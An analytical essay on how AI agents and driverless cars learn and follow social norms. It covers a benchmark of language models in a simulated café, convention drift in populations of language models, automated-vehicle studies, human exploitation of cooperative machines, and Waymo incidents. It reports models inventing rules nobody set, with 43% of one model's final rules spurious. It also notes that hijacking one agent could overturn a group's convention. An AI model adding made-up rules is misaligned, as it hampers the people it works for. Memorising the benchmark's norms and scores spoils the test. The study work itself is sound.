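The setting is a simple grid laid out as a café, with six to ten agents. The model under test controls a newcomer, and a planning program controls the others. The newcomer has a two-part task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and 200 steps to work out a norm already built into the others. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step. Each part of the task earns 10 points and each violation loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. At least one of the scripted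 agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also learn from another agent's violations.

The 50 norms fall into four families:

- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. One forbids everyone to leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when an agent may act. One allows movement only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, which may zigzag or bend.
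- Allocation norms (11) decide who gets a shared resource. One fills the seats in order from left to right, and another sends agents in orange shirts out by one door and those in green by another.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the norms odd, such as queuing in a zigzag, so that a large language model would not have learned them in training. These models are trained on a great deal of text about ordinary manners, so one that queued politely in a simulated café might only be reproducing what it had learned about cafés. Odd norms are also more realistic than they seem, since people enforce plenty of arbitrary rules about what to wear on one's head or how far to stand from a stranger.

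After the 200 steps, the model can no longer change its written hypothesis about the norm. The newcomer then plays three rounds in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. It passes a round only if it finishes the task without ever breaking the norm. The shortest route to the goal always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't pass by luck.

| Rounds passed (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new building |
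|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Four smaller open models passed at most 4% of rounds. Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks in the café, so the errands themselves were easy. In the table's two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, telling the model the norm roughly doubled its score, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than from being unable to follow it.

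The human row overstates how well the average visitor would do. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. Li and colleagues report the best performance on each because they only wanted to check that the puzzles were solvable. Developers have since released stronger models, so the models' scores will date quickly.

### How the models failed

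The pattern of errors may stay relevant longer than the scores. The stronger models' hypotheses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting red Xs.

The models also learned mainly from their own violations. Seeing another agent get a red X helped less, and watching others behave correctly hardly helped at all. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesised that agents must keep more than six squares away from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being penalised, but the model dropped the hypothesis only after it received a penalty itself. Most human participants, by contrast, reported learning from watching others, either alone or in combination with their own mistakes.

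It may be tolerable for a software assistant to learn conventions by breaking them. If it uses the wrong form of address on a forum, it can apologise and do better next time. A self-driving car cannot safely learn who goes first at a crossing this way, because a mistake could injure a pedestrian.

The models also added rules that did not exist. In Opus 5's final hypotheses, 43% of the separate rules were spurious and another 29% restated the instructions. For one norm, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. The benchmark penalizes invented rules only if they stop the newcomer from finishing. In a real shop, they could make an agent hesitate where nobody expects it to.

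Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the hypotheses in this analysis, although it was also one of the models under test. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its accuracy scores, which is enough to trust the broad pattern but perhaps not the exact percentages.

Another test illustrates Lewis's worry that any precedent fits more than one rule. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the norms. It scored lower on the other two, both about forbidden doors, and in one of them it mistook the pauses for a rule about queueing and right of way.

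### Conventions among language models

NormGym's community has a fixed norm and one learner. A group made up entirely of language models can create its own norm if it starts without one.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports a version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had tried on people. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its last five encounters, and its instructions do not mention the wider group. The researchers tested three models from Meta's Llama family and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only one model in each group.

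Every group converged on a single letter. Three of the models reached a shared convention by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won far more often than others, even though the choice should have been arbitrary. This was partly because of individual preference: when the whole alphabet was available, groups settled on A because single agents already favoured it. But bias also emerged when single agents started with none. When the only options were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups went on to favour M.

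This drift arose because agents responded unevenly to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing an agent alone, before any encounters, does not reveal this. Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers need to test for bias in groups as well as in single models. That seems right, and it matters for fairness because a group of purchasing agents could drift in the same way towards one kind of supplier.

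The researchers then planted committed agents, which always used the rival letter, in groups that had already agreed. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention varied widely. In groups of 48 Llama 3 agents that had settled on the less favoured letter, one committed agent (2%) was enough, while a Llama 2 group needed 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had put the threshold at about 25%.

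Tipping shares in the simple game depended on payoffs, but here both letters had the same payoff. The differences came from the model and which letter it favoured. No one could have predicted them from the rules of the game, and anyone who hijacked a single agent in a susceptible group might change the whole group's habits.

An update can also change the norms a model applies. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested how models rate people who help or refuse to help others. Earlier and smaller models tended to rate helping as good and refusing as bad. More recent ones often approved of refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, and the norm could change drastically between versions in the same model family. An online community used to one version of an assistant may therefore find that the next version judges its members differently.

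There is less evidence of harm from such conventions outside the laboratory. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use a constructed scenario to explore how interacting agents in social welfare could produce an implicit form of social scoring. The naming game is also limited, because its agents met at random, exchanged single letters, and never interacted with a different model or a person.

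### Cars that may briefly break the distance rule

*Non-Compliant Behaviour of Automated Vehicles in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Mischinger-Rodziewicz, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) observes that vehicles often briefly fail to keep the legal minimum distance, especially when changing lanes. It describes this convention as typically non-hazardous because human drivers anticipate what the traffic around them will do. Its simulations test what would happen if automated vehicles could do the same where a slip road joins a motorway.

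The AVs in this study normally kept a time gap of 0.9, 1.35 or 1.8 seconds, depending on the scenario. Where breaches were legal, they could shorten the gap near the slip road to between 0.6 and 1 second, for at most three to five seconds. This was the only form of non-compliance in the study, which did not include speeding or running red lights.

| AV share and normal gap | Change in main-road travel time when breaches are allowed | Slip-road queue, banned → allowed (km) | Slip-road congestion, banned → allowed (minutes) |
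|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 0.90 s | +1.3% | 1.05 → 1.05 | 37.9 → 36.9 |
| 25%, 1.35 s | +0.4% | 1.38 → 1.18 | 47.5 → 47.9 |
| 25%, 1.80 s | +0.7% | 1.48 → 1.11 | 56.2 → 46.6 |
| 50%, 0.90 s | +0.4% | 0.95 → 1.10 | 22.7 → 24.3 |
| 50%, 1.35 s | +3.7% | 1.77 → 1.37 | 42.6 → 41.7 |
| 50%, 1.80 s | +1.1% | 1.89 → 1.54 | 69.5 → 58.9 |

Letting the AVs break the rule mainly helped drivers waiting to join the motorway, and mainly when the AVs were otherwise cautious. When the AVs normally kept a gap of 1.8 seconds, the queue on the slip road was about a fifth to a quarter shorter and congestion there cleared about ten minutes sooner. Traffic already on the motorway lost a little time in every scenario.

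The normal following distance affected travel time far more than breaches of the rule did. When half the vehicles were AVs and all of them obeyed the rule, main-road travel time was 23% lower with the shortest following distance and 41% higher with the longest, compared with all-human traffic. A regulator worried about congestion would therefore achieve more by setting the normal following distance than by allowing exceptions to the rule.

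The results that Mischinger-Rodziewicz and colleagues tabulate cover travel time and congestion but not crashes or near misses, so they don't show whether the breaches are safe. The argument that the breaches are harmless depends on human drivers anticipating what others will do. An AV would have to anticipate as well as they do, and the human driver behind it would have to anticipate the AV's moves, but may not expect a machine to squeeze into a gap of 0.6 seconds.

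### Training for normative competence

If agents are poor at finding norms, developers could train them to do it. Li and colleagues tried this on a small open model, training it on 33 of their norms and testing it on 17 others. They compared several exercises, including picking the right norm from a list, choosing a permissible move, and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. The untrained model passed none of its 51 test rounds in the café. Combining the exercises in moving and judging gave the best result, which was seven rounds passed, but the model still hardly revised its hypotheses after watching other agents. Practice on similar puzzles was clearly not enough here, though a larger model or a different method might do better.

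Institutions could also reduce how much agents have to guess. A trade association or a citizens' panel could publish examples of acceptable conduct and answer questions from agents as they work. An agent could then ask whether to wait for a reply before cancelling a booking, instead of learning the convention by making a mistake that annoys someone. This approach combines redesign with adaptation, and it shares a problem with rulebooks because the panel has to anticipate the question or be available when it comes up.

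A more basic objection is that an agent good at learning norms will learn bad ones equally well. NormGym unintentionally illustrates this. Seven of its 50 norms sort agents by social group, such as by giving each shirt colour its own seating area, so an agent with full marks has learned to segregate itself. Sorting by shirt colour hurts nobody, but machines can also learn discrimination from human behaviour.

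Learning from sanctions makes the problem worse in some places. On a road where drivers tailgate anyone who keeps to the speed limit, an agent that treats tailgating as evidence of a mistake will learn to speed. Sanctions also come only from people who can impose them, so the agent gets no signal from a pedestrian who gives up waiting and walks to the next crossing.

The best reply to this objection is that an agent can know a norm without obeying it. An autonomous vehicle that knows local drivers roll through stop signs can still stop, and can brake earlier because it expects the car behind to keep rolling. A vehicle unaware of the habit would also stop, but would be more likely to be hit from behind. Agents should therefore still learn norms, but the objection is a good reason not to train them only to conform, as NormGym's scoring does by penalizing every violation and giving no credit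 for a justified refusal. The standard for refusing has to come from outside the local pattern of rewards and punishments, such as from the law or a principle that the agent's maker can defend in public.

### People in simulations

Norms are harder to infer in real communities than in NormGym. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its residents follow a script. People in a café let some offences go, glare at others, and disagree about which ones deserve a glare. They also make allowances for newcomers and sometimes explain the rule. In one respect the benchmark may be too hard. Most real norms resemble something a language model has read about, so a model that fails at zigzag queues might do well at ordinary ones.

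Groups of language models are not a safe substitute for groups of people. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* argues that the models' own biases may make simulated debates less realistic. Ashery and colleagues did not intend their agents to stand in for people, and the collective bias they found is a reason for caution about using them that way. Their results apply most directly to settings where software agents mainly deal with one another, such as automated purchasing, and have little bearing on cars.

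Traffic simulations usually vary the share of AVs without changing how the simulated humans drive. On a real motorway, a commuter who notices that AVs always leave a generous gap can start cutting into it every morning, and other commuters can copy them.

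## Experiments with human drivers and players

If commuters learn to cut into the large gaps that AVs leave, forecasts that assume human drivers will behave as they do now would be unreliable. Researchers have looked for such changes in driving simulators, on a quiet public road and in games played for money. Their experiments bear on whether people are better off with a machine that yields as a person would, and whether they take advantage of one that always gives way.

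### A car that yields as people do

When two cars reach a junction without signals at the same moment, the drivers usually settle who goes first by watching each other's speed. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a yielding algorithm for this situation. It uses a neural network trained on data from earlier encounters between pairs of human drivers. As the autonomous vehicle approaches, the network repeatedly decides whether the vehicle should cross or keep slowing down.

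The experiment compared this car with two others that ignored what the human driver did. One slowed to a steady low speed as it approached the junction, and the other drove straight through. Fifty New Yorkers, with a mean age of 27, encountered all three cars in virtual reality at four types of junction and rated each encounter.

| Difference in mean rating | Hesitation | Relaxation | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
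| Human-trained car compared with creeping car | −0.39 | +0.55 | −0.49 |
| Human-trained car compared with never-yielding car | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.90 | −0.78 |

After allowing for the other factors, the car's behaviour accounted for about 18% of the variation in relaxation and 15% in stress, but only 2.5% in hesitation. Drivers hesitated no more in front of the car that never yielded than in front of the human-trained one. One participant said that the firmness of the car that never yielded made it easy to know who should wait.

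The creeping car was supposed to represent an AV that always yields, but it never stopped to let anyone go. One participant called it "pushy aggressive" because it resembled drivers who inch forward to hurry others along. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a car that slows ambiguously, but weak evidence against one that clearly stops and waits. It also can't separate the effect of responding to the other driver from the effect of responding in a human way, since only the human-trained car responded at all.

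Familiarity was a poor guide to good driving. Participants rated the human-trained car the most familiar, at 8.3 out of 10, but the never-yielding car got 7.4. When the researchers questioned people who strongly disliked the never-yielding car, all but two said they expected to meet such driving in New York. One gave it 10 for familiarity but found the encounter very stressful. An AV that copied local habits without selecting among them could therefore be familiar to people and still distress them.

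The interviews also showed that drivers' conventions can differ from the law. In New York, if two cars arrive together at right angles, the driver on the left must yield to the one on the right. Only four of the 50 participants said they considered this rule. Forty-six mentioned who arrived first, 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning, and many believed that a car going straight has priority over one that is turning. An AV that followed the official rule would be acting legally but would surprise most of them.

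British drivers seem to want AVs to use their priority, at least when watching videos. Zhou, Woodman and Su (2026) showed 103 UK drivers videos of simulated conflicts between an AV and a human-driven car. The conflicts varied in who had priority (the AV, the human or unclear), whether the cars' paths crossed or wove together, and whether the AV drove assertively or defensively.

Participants preferred the AV to assert itself when it had the right of way and to hold back when the human had it. When priority was unclear, they generally preferred defensive driving, though they accepted assertiveness in slow crossing conflicts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that AVs should not always yield. But their participants had nothing to lose, and it is easier to approve of an assertive AV on a screen than in traffic, where it may take a gap one was about to use. The preference also assumes that both sides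 agree on who has priority, and the New York interviews give reason to doubt that they always will.

### Drivers in front of a marked car

In the crossing game, a reliable label lets pedestrians step out safely in front of even the first AV in town. Two experiments tested for a similar effect among drivers by changing how a car looked while keeping its driving the same.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on a straight public road in the Netherlands. Eighteen men, driving their own cars, each encountered the same Toyota Prius in ten runs, always with the same professional driver. In six runs the Prius carried a "Self-driving" sticker and a fake roof sensor, and the driver held the bottom of the steering wheel, where his hands were harder to see. As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, the waiting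 participant lowered his hand to mark the last moment at which he would still have pulled out in front of it.

Participants indicated significantly smaller gaps in front of the marked car. Before the last three marked runs, half of them read that the car drove very safely and could accurately predict what others would do. Their mean gap then fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, a difference of about 14 metres at that speed. After this message, participants who overtook the car pulled back in 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds in marked runs without any message. The other half read a warning that the car might fail to detect things, which made no significant difference. Participants explained that they could see a driver on board who would take over if something went wrong.

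The label affected only manoeuvres in front of the car, where the Prius would have had to brake. When participants followed the marked car, half left more room than they had behind the unmarked one and half left less. Soni and colleagues see a potential for drivers to exploit AVs. Participants may also have been relying on the AV reasonably, because a car that reacts faster than a person can needs a smaller gap to stay safe. The trust ratings don't show which explanation is right. Participants trusted the marked car no more than the unmarked one overall, but those who reported more trust in it tended to accept smaller gaps.

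All the participants were men, and most had a technical background. They signalled by hand which gaps they would take, without pulling out. The favourable message always came late in the session, so practice may explain part of its effect, although the drivers who read the warning had just as much practice and didn't change.

The British research organisation TRL carried out a larger test for GATEway, a project on automated transport in Greenwich, London. In the test, reported in *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), 60 drivers in a simulator tried to cross a stream of 20 cars travelling at 20 mph. The gaps between the cars grew gradually from 0.5 to 6.5 seconds. AVs made up either 20% or 80% of the stream. TRL had told the drivers in an information sheet that AVs avoid risk and obey traffic law.

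Drivers accepted a mean gap of 4.42 seconds when most of the cars were AVs and 4.62 seconds when few were. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but amounts to less than two metres of road. Drivers also didn't pull out in front of AVs disproportionately often. When AVs were 20% of the traffic, between 16% and 20% of the crossings were in front of an AV, and when they were 80%, 82% or 83% were. The gaps drivers accepted in front of AVs were no smaller than those in front of human-driven cars. These results are evidence against deliberate exploitation, though the design gave drivers little choice, since they had to take whichever car followed the first gap that felt big enough.

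In a separate task, drivers had to overtake a slow car and could pull out in front of a vehicle approaching in the overtaking lane. They pulled out in front of it in 7.5% of runs when it was human-driven, 12.5% when it was an AV with a discreet roof sensor and 17.5% when the sensor was conspicuous. This pattern is consistent with drivers exploiting AVs. But there were only 45 such manoeuvres in 360 runs, a few drivers made a large share of them, and TRL judged the numbers too small for a robust test.

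A more conspicuous sensor had no effect on the gaps drivers accepted at the junction. When AVs were rare, it was associated with more false starts, in which drivers pressed the accelerator and then changed their minds. Even the discreet sensor was visible, and most participants found the AVs easy to identify, so TRL was comparing a more obvious label with a less obvious one. An unlabelled AV might have produced a different result.

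Other small studies reviewed by Soni and colleagues suggest why labels can appear to have no effect. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, those who believed in AVs followed one more closely than they followed a human driver, sceptics left more room, and neutral drivers kept the same distance from both. An average over all ten could easily hide both reactions. In a German simulator, 17 drivers under time pressure, which the TRL experiment did not include, were more likely to pull out in front of an AV than in front of a human driver.

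### Games against cooperative machines

Economic games let researchers study the temptation to take advantage of a machine without the complications of traffic. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used nine online experiments with almost 2,000 people to test whether people treat a machine as fairly as they treat a stranger.

Their Trust game gave the clearest result. The first player could stop, which left both players with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player could then share, so that both got 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players, 75% shared when the first player was a person, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent.

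The AI agents in the initial experiments cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so the only difference was what participants knew about their partner. Participants didn't expect the AI to behave worse than a human. Among second players, 83% predicted that the AI would cooperate, and 79% predicted that a human would. Distrust therefore can't explain the result, and in any case the second player already knew that the first had cooperated.

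People took advantage of machines mostly when they gained by it, so a wish to beat the machine doesn't explain their behavior well. In the Stag Hunt game, a player who abandons a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have by cooperating. People cooperated with machines in that game nearly as often as with humans.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American players. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reports that the difference between how much people cooperated with human and artificial partners was much smaller in Japan.

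| Players who cooperated | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

In the United States, the odds that a second player in the Trust game would share with an AI were about a sixth of the odds of sharing with a human. In Japan the ratio was about two thirds, with a confidence interval from one third to 1.28, so the data are compatible with anything from substantial exploitation to none. Karpus and colleagues write that exploitation is absent in Japan, but the interval is too wide to support that claim. There is much better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least when the two games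 are pooled. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, the difference between the countries was not significant.

Guilt followed the same pattern, with people who had exploited a cooperative AI rating theirs at 2.5 out of 6 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues mention Japanese traditions in which objects can have souls, but their experiment didn't test whether these explain the difference. Other surveys have found that people in Japan view robots less favourably than Westerners do. Both samples came from online labour markets, and the Japanese one was more than two thirds male.

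The American result held up when the 2021 researchers described the AI differently. Second players in the Trust game still exploited it when they knew its earnings went to an institution. In Chicken, the game closest to a dispute over who goes first on a road, players cooperated more in the repeat experiments than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious during the pandemic.

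A final game tested how people respond to kindness. The partner took a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. The participant, who moved last, could then share, so that both got one dollar, or take two dollars and leave the partner with nothing. 43% of participants shared with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI.

Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms won people's cooperation over repeated games but lost it once people knew they were playing with a machine. Hiding that an agent is a machine might therefore preserve cooperation, but the researchers warn that people who suspect any stranger may be a machine could start treating human strangers as they treat machines.

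### Groups and conditional cooperation

Labelling a machine as AI may matter less once people can see how it behaves. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) formed online groups of three people and one artificial player. The groups repeatedly played a public-goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Cooperation depended on how the players behaved, not on whether the fourth player was labelled as AI.

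This experiment differs from the American Trust game in two ways that could explain the contrast. The players met repeatedly, so they could judge by behavior as well as by a label. Also, anyone who held back money to exploit the machine deprived two other people of it too.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people exchanged messages with AI agents built on large language models, then played social dilemma games with them. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke their promises. The selfish agents and the cooperative agents, which people could count on to be generous, drew less.

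Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, offer a theoretical reason why unconditional generosity may fail to make others cooperate. Suppose five players can each pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by *r* and shared equally. A player who pays in gets back only *r*/5, so paying is worthwhile only if *r* is at least 5. Replacing some players with agents that always pay makes everyone richer but doesn't change how much a player gets back by paying.

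Now suppose that half of the other four players are agents that copy whatever the player does. Paying 1 brings in two more contributions, and the player gets back 3*r*/5. Contributing is then worthwhile once *r* reaches about 1.7. In general the threshold is

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (ρ*k* + 1)

where *k* is the number of other players and ρ is the share of them that are copying agents. Hintze and Adami also let players control the agents. The players learned to make the agents pay while holding back their own money.

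The "human players" in the press summary *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) were simulated strategies that evolved over thousands of generations in a computer model. No people took part. The model also gives each agent one player to copy. An agent in a real group would first have to see what the people around it did, and then decide whom to mirror when they disagree.

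Taken with the driving studies, this work favours agents whose cooperation depends on the situation over agents that always give way. The human-trained car responded to the other driver, and British drivers wanted an AV to yield or go according to who had priority. But mirroring is much safer in a money game than on a road. A purchasing agent can match a bad offer, but an AV that matched another driver's recklessness would endanger everyone nearby.

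### Driving assistance and reciprocity

Machines can also change how people treat each other. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) studied 300 people in 150 pairs. Each pair used the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other on a single road. People gave way more often with automatic braking, but with automatic steering they did not develop the habit of returning the favour when the other driver gave way.

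Shirado and colleagues suggest that braking assistance supports a person's own decisions, while steering assistance replaces them. A simpler possibility is that automatic braking still leaves two drivers facing each other, so one of them has to give way, while automatic steering removes the need to decide who gives way.

In a follow-up, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs play the same kind of game with either physical or virtual robot cars. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* reports that steering assistance improved players' performance but focused them on their own interests. Losing the habit of reciprocity may therefore do no harm while the assistance works, but it would matter on a road too narrow for swerving or when the other party is a cyclist without assistance.

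Given these results, making human drivers more like machines, one of Nyholm and Smids' options for mixed traffic, could weaken the conventions that AVs are supposed to learn.

### Simulators, small stakes and short sessions

In the follow-up, people communicated and reciprocated more with physical cars than with virtual ones, so the simulator experiments in New York and Greenwich may understate how considerate drivers would be on a real street. But even the physical cars were small robots that couldn't hurt anyone, and fear of a crash might change behaviour more than the switch from virtual to physical cars did.

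Stakes were low in the money games too. An American player gained 60 cents by exploiting a partner in the Trust game. A larger prize might tempt more people to exploit both humans and machines, which could narrow or widen the difference in how people treat the two.

The most serious limit of these experiments is probably their short length. Yang and colleagues' sessions lasted about 50 minutes and TRL's about 90. TRL gave its drivers an information sheet because the trial was too short for them to learn how AVs behave. Such experiments record how people react to what they have heard about AVs, whereas a convention of cutting in front of AVs would develop over months as drivers learned that the vehicles always brake. Drivers in Soni and colleagues' test did pull back in sooner with each overtaking manoeuvre, which may be an early sign of that learning, but they did so in only one style of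 overtaking.

None of the driving experiments tested the same AV with drivers from two countries. The comparison between Japan and the United States makes it plausible that cautious AVs would have less trouble in Tokyo than in New York, but people who feel guilty about taking money from a machine may not feel guilty about taking a gap in traffic from one.

The results of the money games apply more directly to software agents than to cars. Online buyers and sellers are often anonymous, deal for small sums and can't injure each other, much like players in the Trust game. An American marketplace that labels its agents as AI and lets them make generous first offers should expect some customers to take advantage without reciprocating. If customers deal with an agent repeatedly, its operator can base later offers on how they responded to earlier ones.

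## Observation of driverless cars on public streets

The danger is real on public streets, unlike in experiments, and in some cities the same driverless cars come past every day. Researchers have filmed encounters with the cars, companies have counted crashes, and regulators have collected reports of what went wrong. These records give quite different impressions of how well the cars perform, largely because they measure different things.

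### A rule that belonged to one stretch of road

Some conventions are so local that no national rulebook is likely to contain them. In 2023 Quante, Gimm and Schießl of the German Aerospace Center published a study of a place where the road narrows from both sides and oncoming drivers have to take turns. They analysed the cars' paths in 209 encounters. Who went first depended mainly on the direction of travel and less on who arrived first. Drivers from one side tended to go through while drivers from the other side waited.

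All these drivers were human. A driverless car that went by order of arrival would cause problems there whichever side it came from. If it came from the favoured side but arrived second, it would stop for a driver who was already waiting for it. If it came from the other side and arrived first, it would pull into the gap in front of a driver who expected it to wait.

The habit looks like a convention in Lewis's sense, because favouring the opposite direction would presumably have worked just as well. But the analysis was exploratory and covered only one site, where a slope or a better view could have given drivers from one direction a practical reason to go first.

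An AV would need to know the habit in either case. A fleet that passes daily could learn it from its own recordings and store it with the map, which is about as easy as adaptation gets. Redesign would also be easy, since a priority sign would show both visitors and machines who goes first. The habit is also fairer than the 6–4 split in the bargaining models, because most people who drive through the gap one way will later drive back the other way.

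### The family at the kerb

Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked for this sort of trouble with real self-driving systems in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed while riding in Waymo's driverless taxis and in Teslas running "Full Self-Driving" software. The study focuses on yielding, and found that the cars sometimes failed to give way and sometimes failed to go when another road user gave way to them.

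The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter. A family of four is standing at the kerb of a US residential street that has no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger rolls down the window and yells, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

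From a human driver, slowing down would have been an offer to let the family cross. The wave would have declined it, and the driver would probably have driven on. The car stopped instead, which in effect repeated the offer, and the family accepted after 11 seconds. In terms of the crossing game, both sides first waited and then both went.

Brown says the car doesn't understand the signals. This is right about the wave, but the dangerous moment came at the end, and the car could have avoided it without understanding gestures. Staying still while people were walking in front of it would have been annoying but safe. Brown also says in the university's account that the vehicle "ends up driving into them anyway", which overstates what happened in the example, since the family jumped clear.

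The method can show how an encounter goes wrong, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens. Enthusiasts choose what to upload and have less reason to upload uneventful rides, and the researchers chose to study a few sequences in depth. Their footage also dates from 2023 or earlier, and both companies have changed their software many times since.

### Slow decisions at four-way stops

Brown has continued this work with colleagues at Stockholm and Linköping universities. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars*, last updated in March 2026, describes what Brown saw while filming in American cities, where four-way stops are common. Human drivers at these stops settle who arrived first in what Brown calls a "subtle cooperative dance". The AV stops and waits a very long time before moving. When it moves, another car sometimes moves at the same moment, perhaps because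 its driver has given up waiting. The AV then stops again, and nobody knows what it will do next.

The AV may correctly identify who has priority at such a junction but still get the timing wrong. Drivers treat a slight roll forward or a slight slowing as a sign of what a car is about to do, and they respond almost at once. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers combine such movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. If a car pauses too long, other drivers therefore take the pause as a signal to go ahead, regardless of what the car's software is computing.

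Hannah Pelikan, a researcher at Linköping, has ridden in self-driving shuttle buses over a long period and filmed them. The buses sometimes stop suddenly, which may be the safest choice from a technical point of view but confuses and frustrates people who are trying to get somewhere. Pelikan argues that interaction between people has no "time-out mode", so people also interpret a stop as a message, and stopping can cause new problems. She thinks the bus should speed up when people are making room for it.

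Engineers hesitate to build that because a vehicle that misses an offer wastes a few seconds, while one that accepts an offer meant for somebody else may hit a person. The headlight flash shows how easily the second mistake could happen. In any single encounter, then, it makes sense for the machine to lean towards waiting. But its caution also delays the people queuing behind it, and the calculation leaves out that delay unless its designers include it.

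### When every car stops for the same reason

Brown's *Driverless cars*, first published in The Conversation, describes how readily self-driving cars stop in the middle of the road when something seems wrong. One stopped car is a nuisance, but many cars running the same software can stop at the same time.

*Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) describes a video from Brannan Street in San Francisco, in which 23 Waymo cars are lined up behind a van. The van had apparently stopped in the traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going round it. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Human drivers generally do the same where no written exception applies. In another part of the video, a faulty railway crossing gate keeps opening and closing. Other drivers carefully drive round the gate and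 a waiting Waymo, which eventually turns into a parking space.

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) lists several embarrassments for Waymo, including one in December 2025, when its cars also stopped at junctions during a power cut in San Francisco. The law simply requires drivers to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars were designed to follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that answers came late and cars sat in the road.

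Young's model of convention leaves out this correlated error. When a traffic light fails, human drivers hesitate for different lengths of time and for different reasons, so somebody soon goes. The blackout also shows that video can be misleading evidence, because clips of stranded cars spread widely while nobody had a reason to film the 7,000 successful crossings.

### How Waymo compares its crashes with people's

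Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo calculated that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also gives the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

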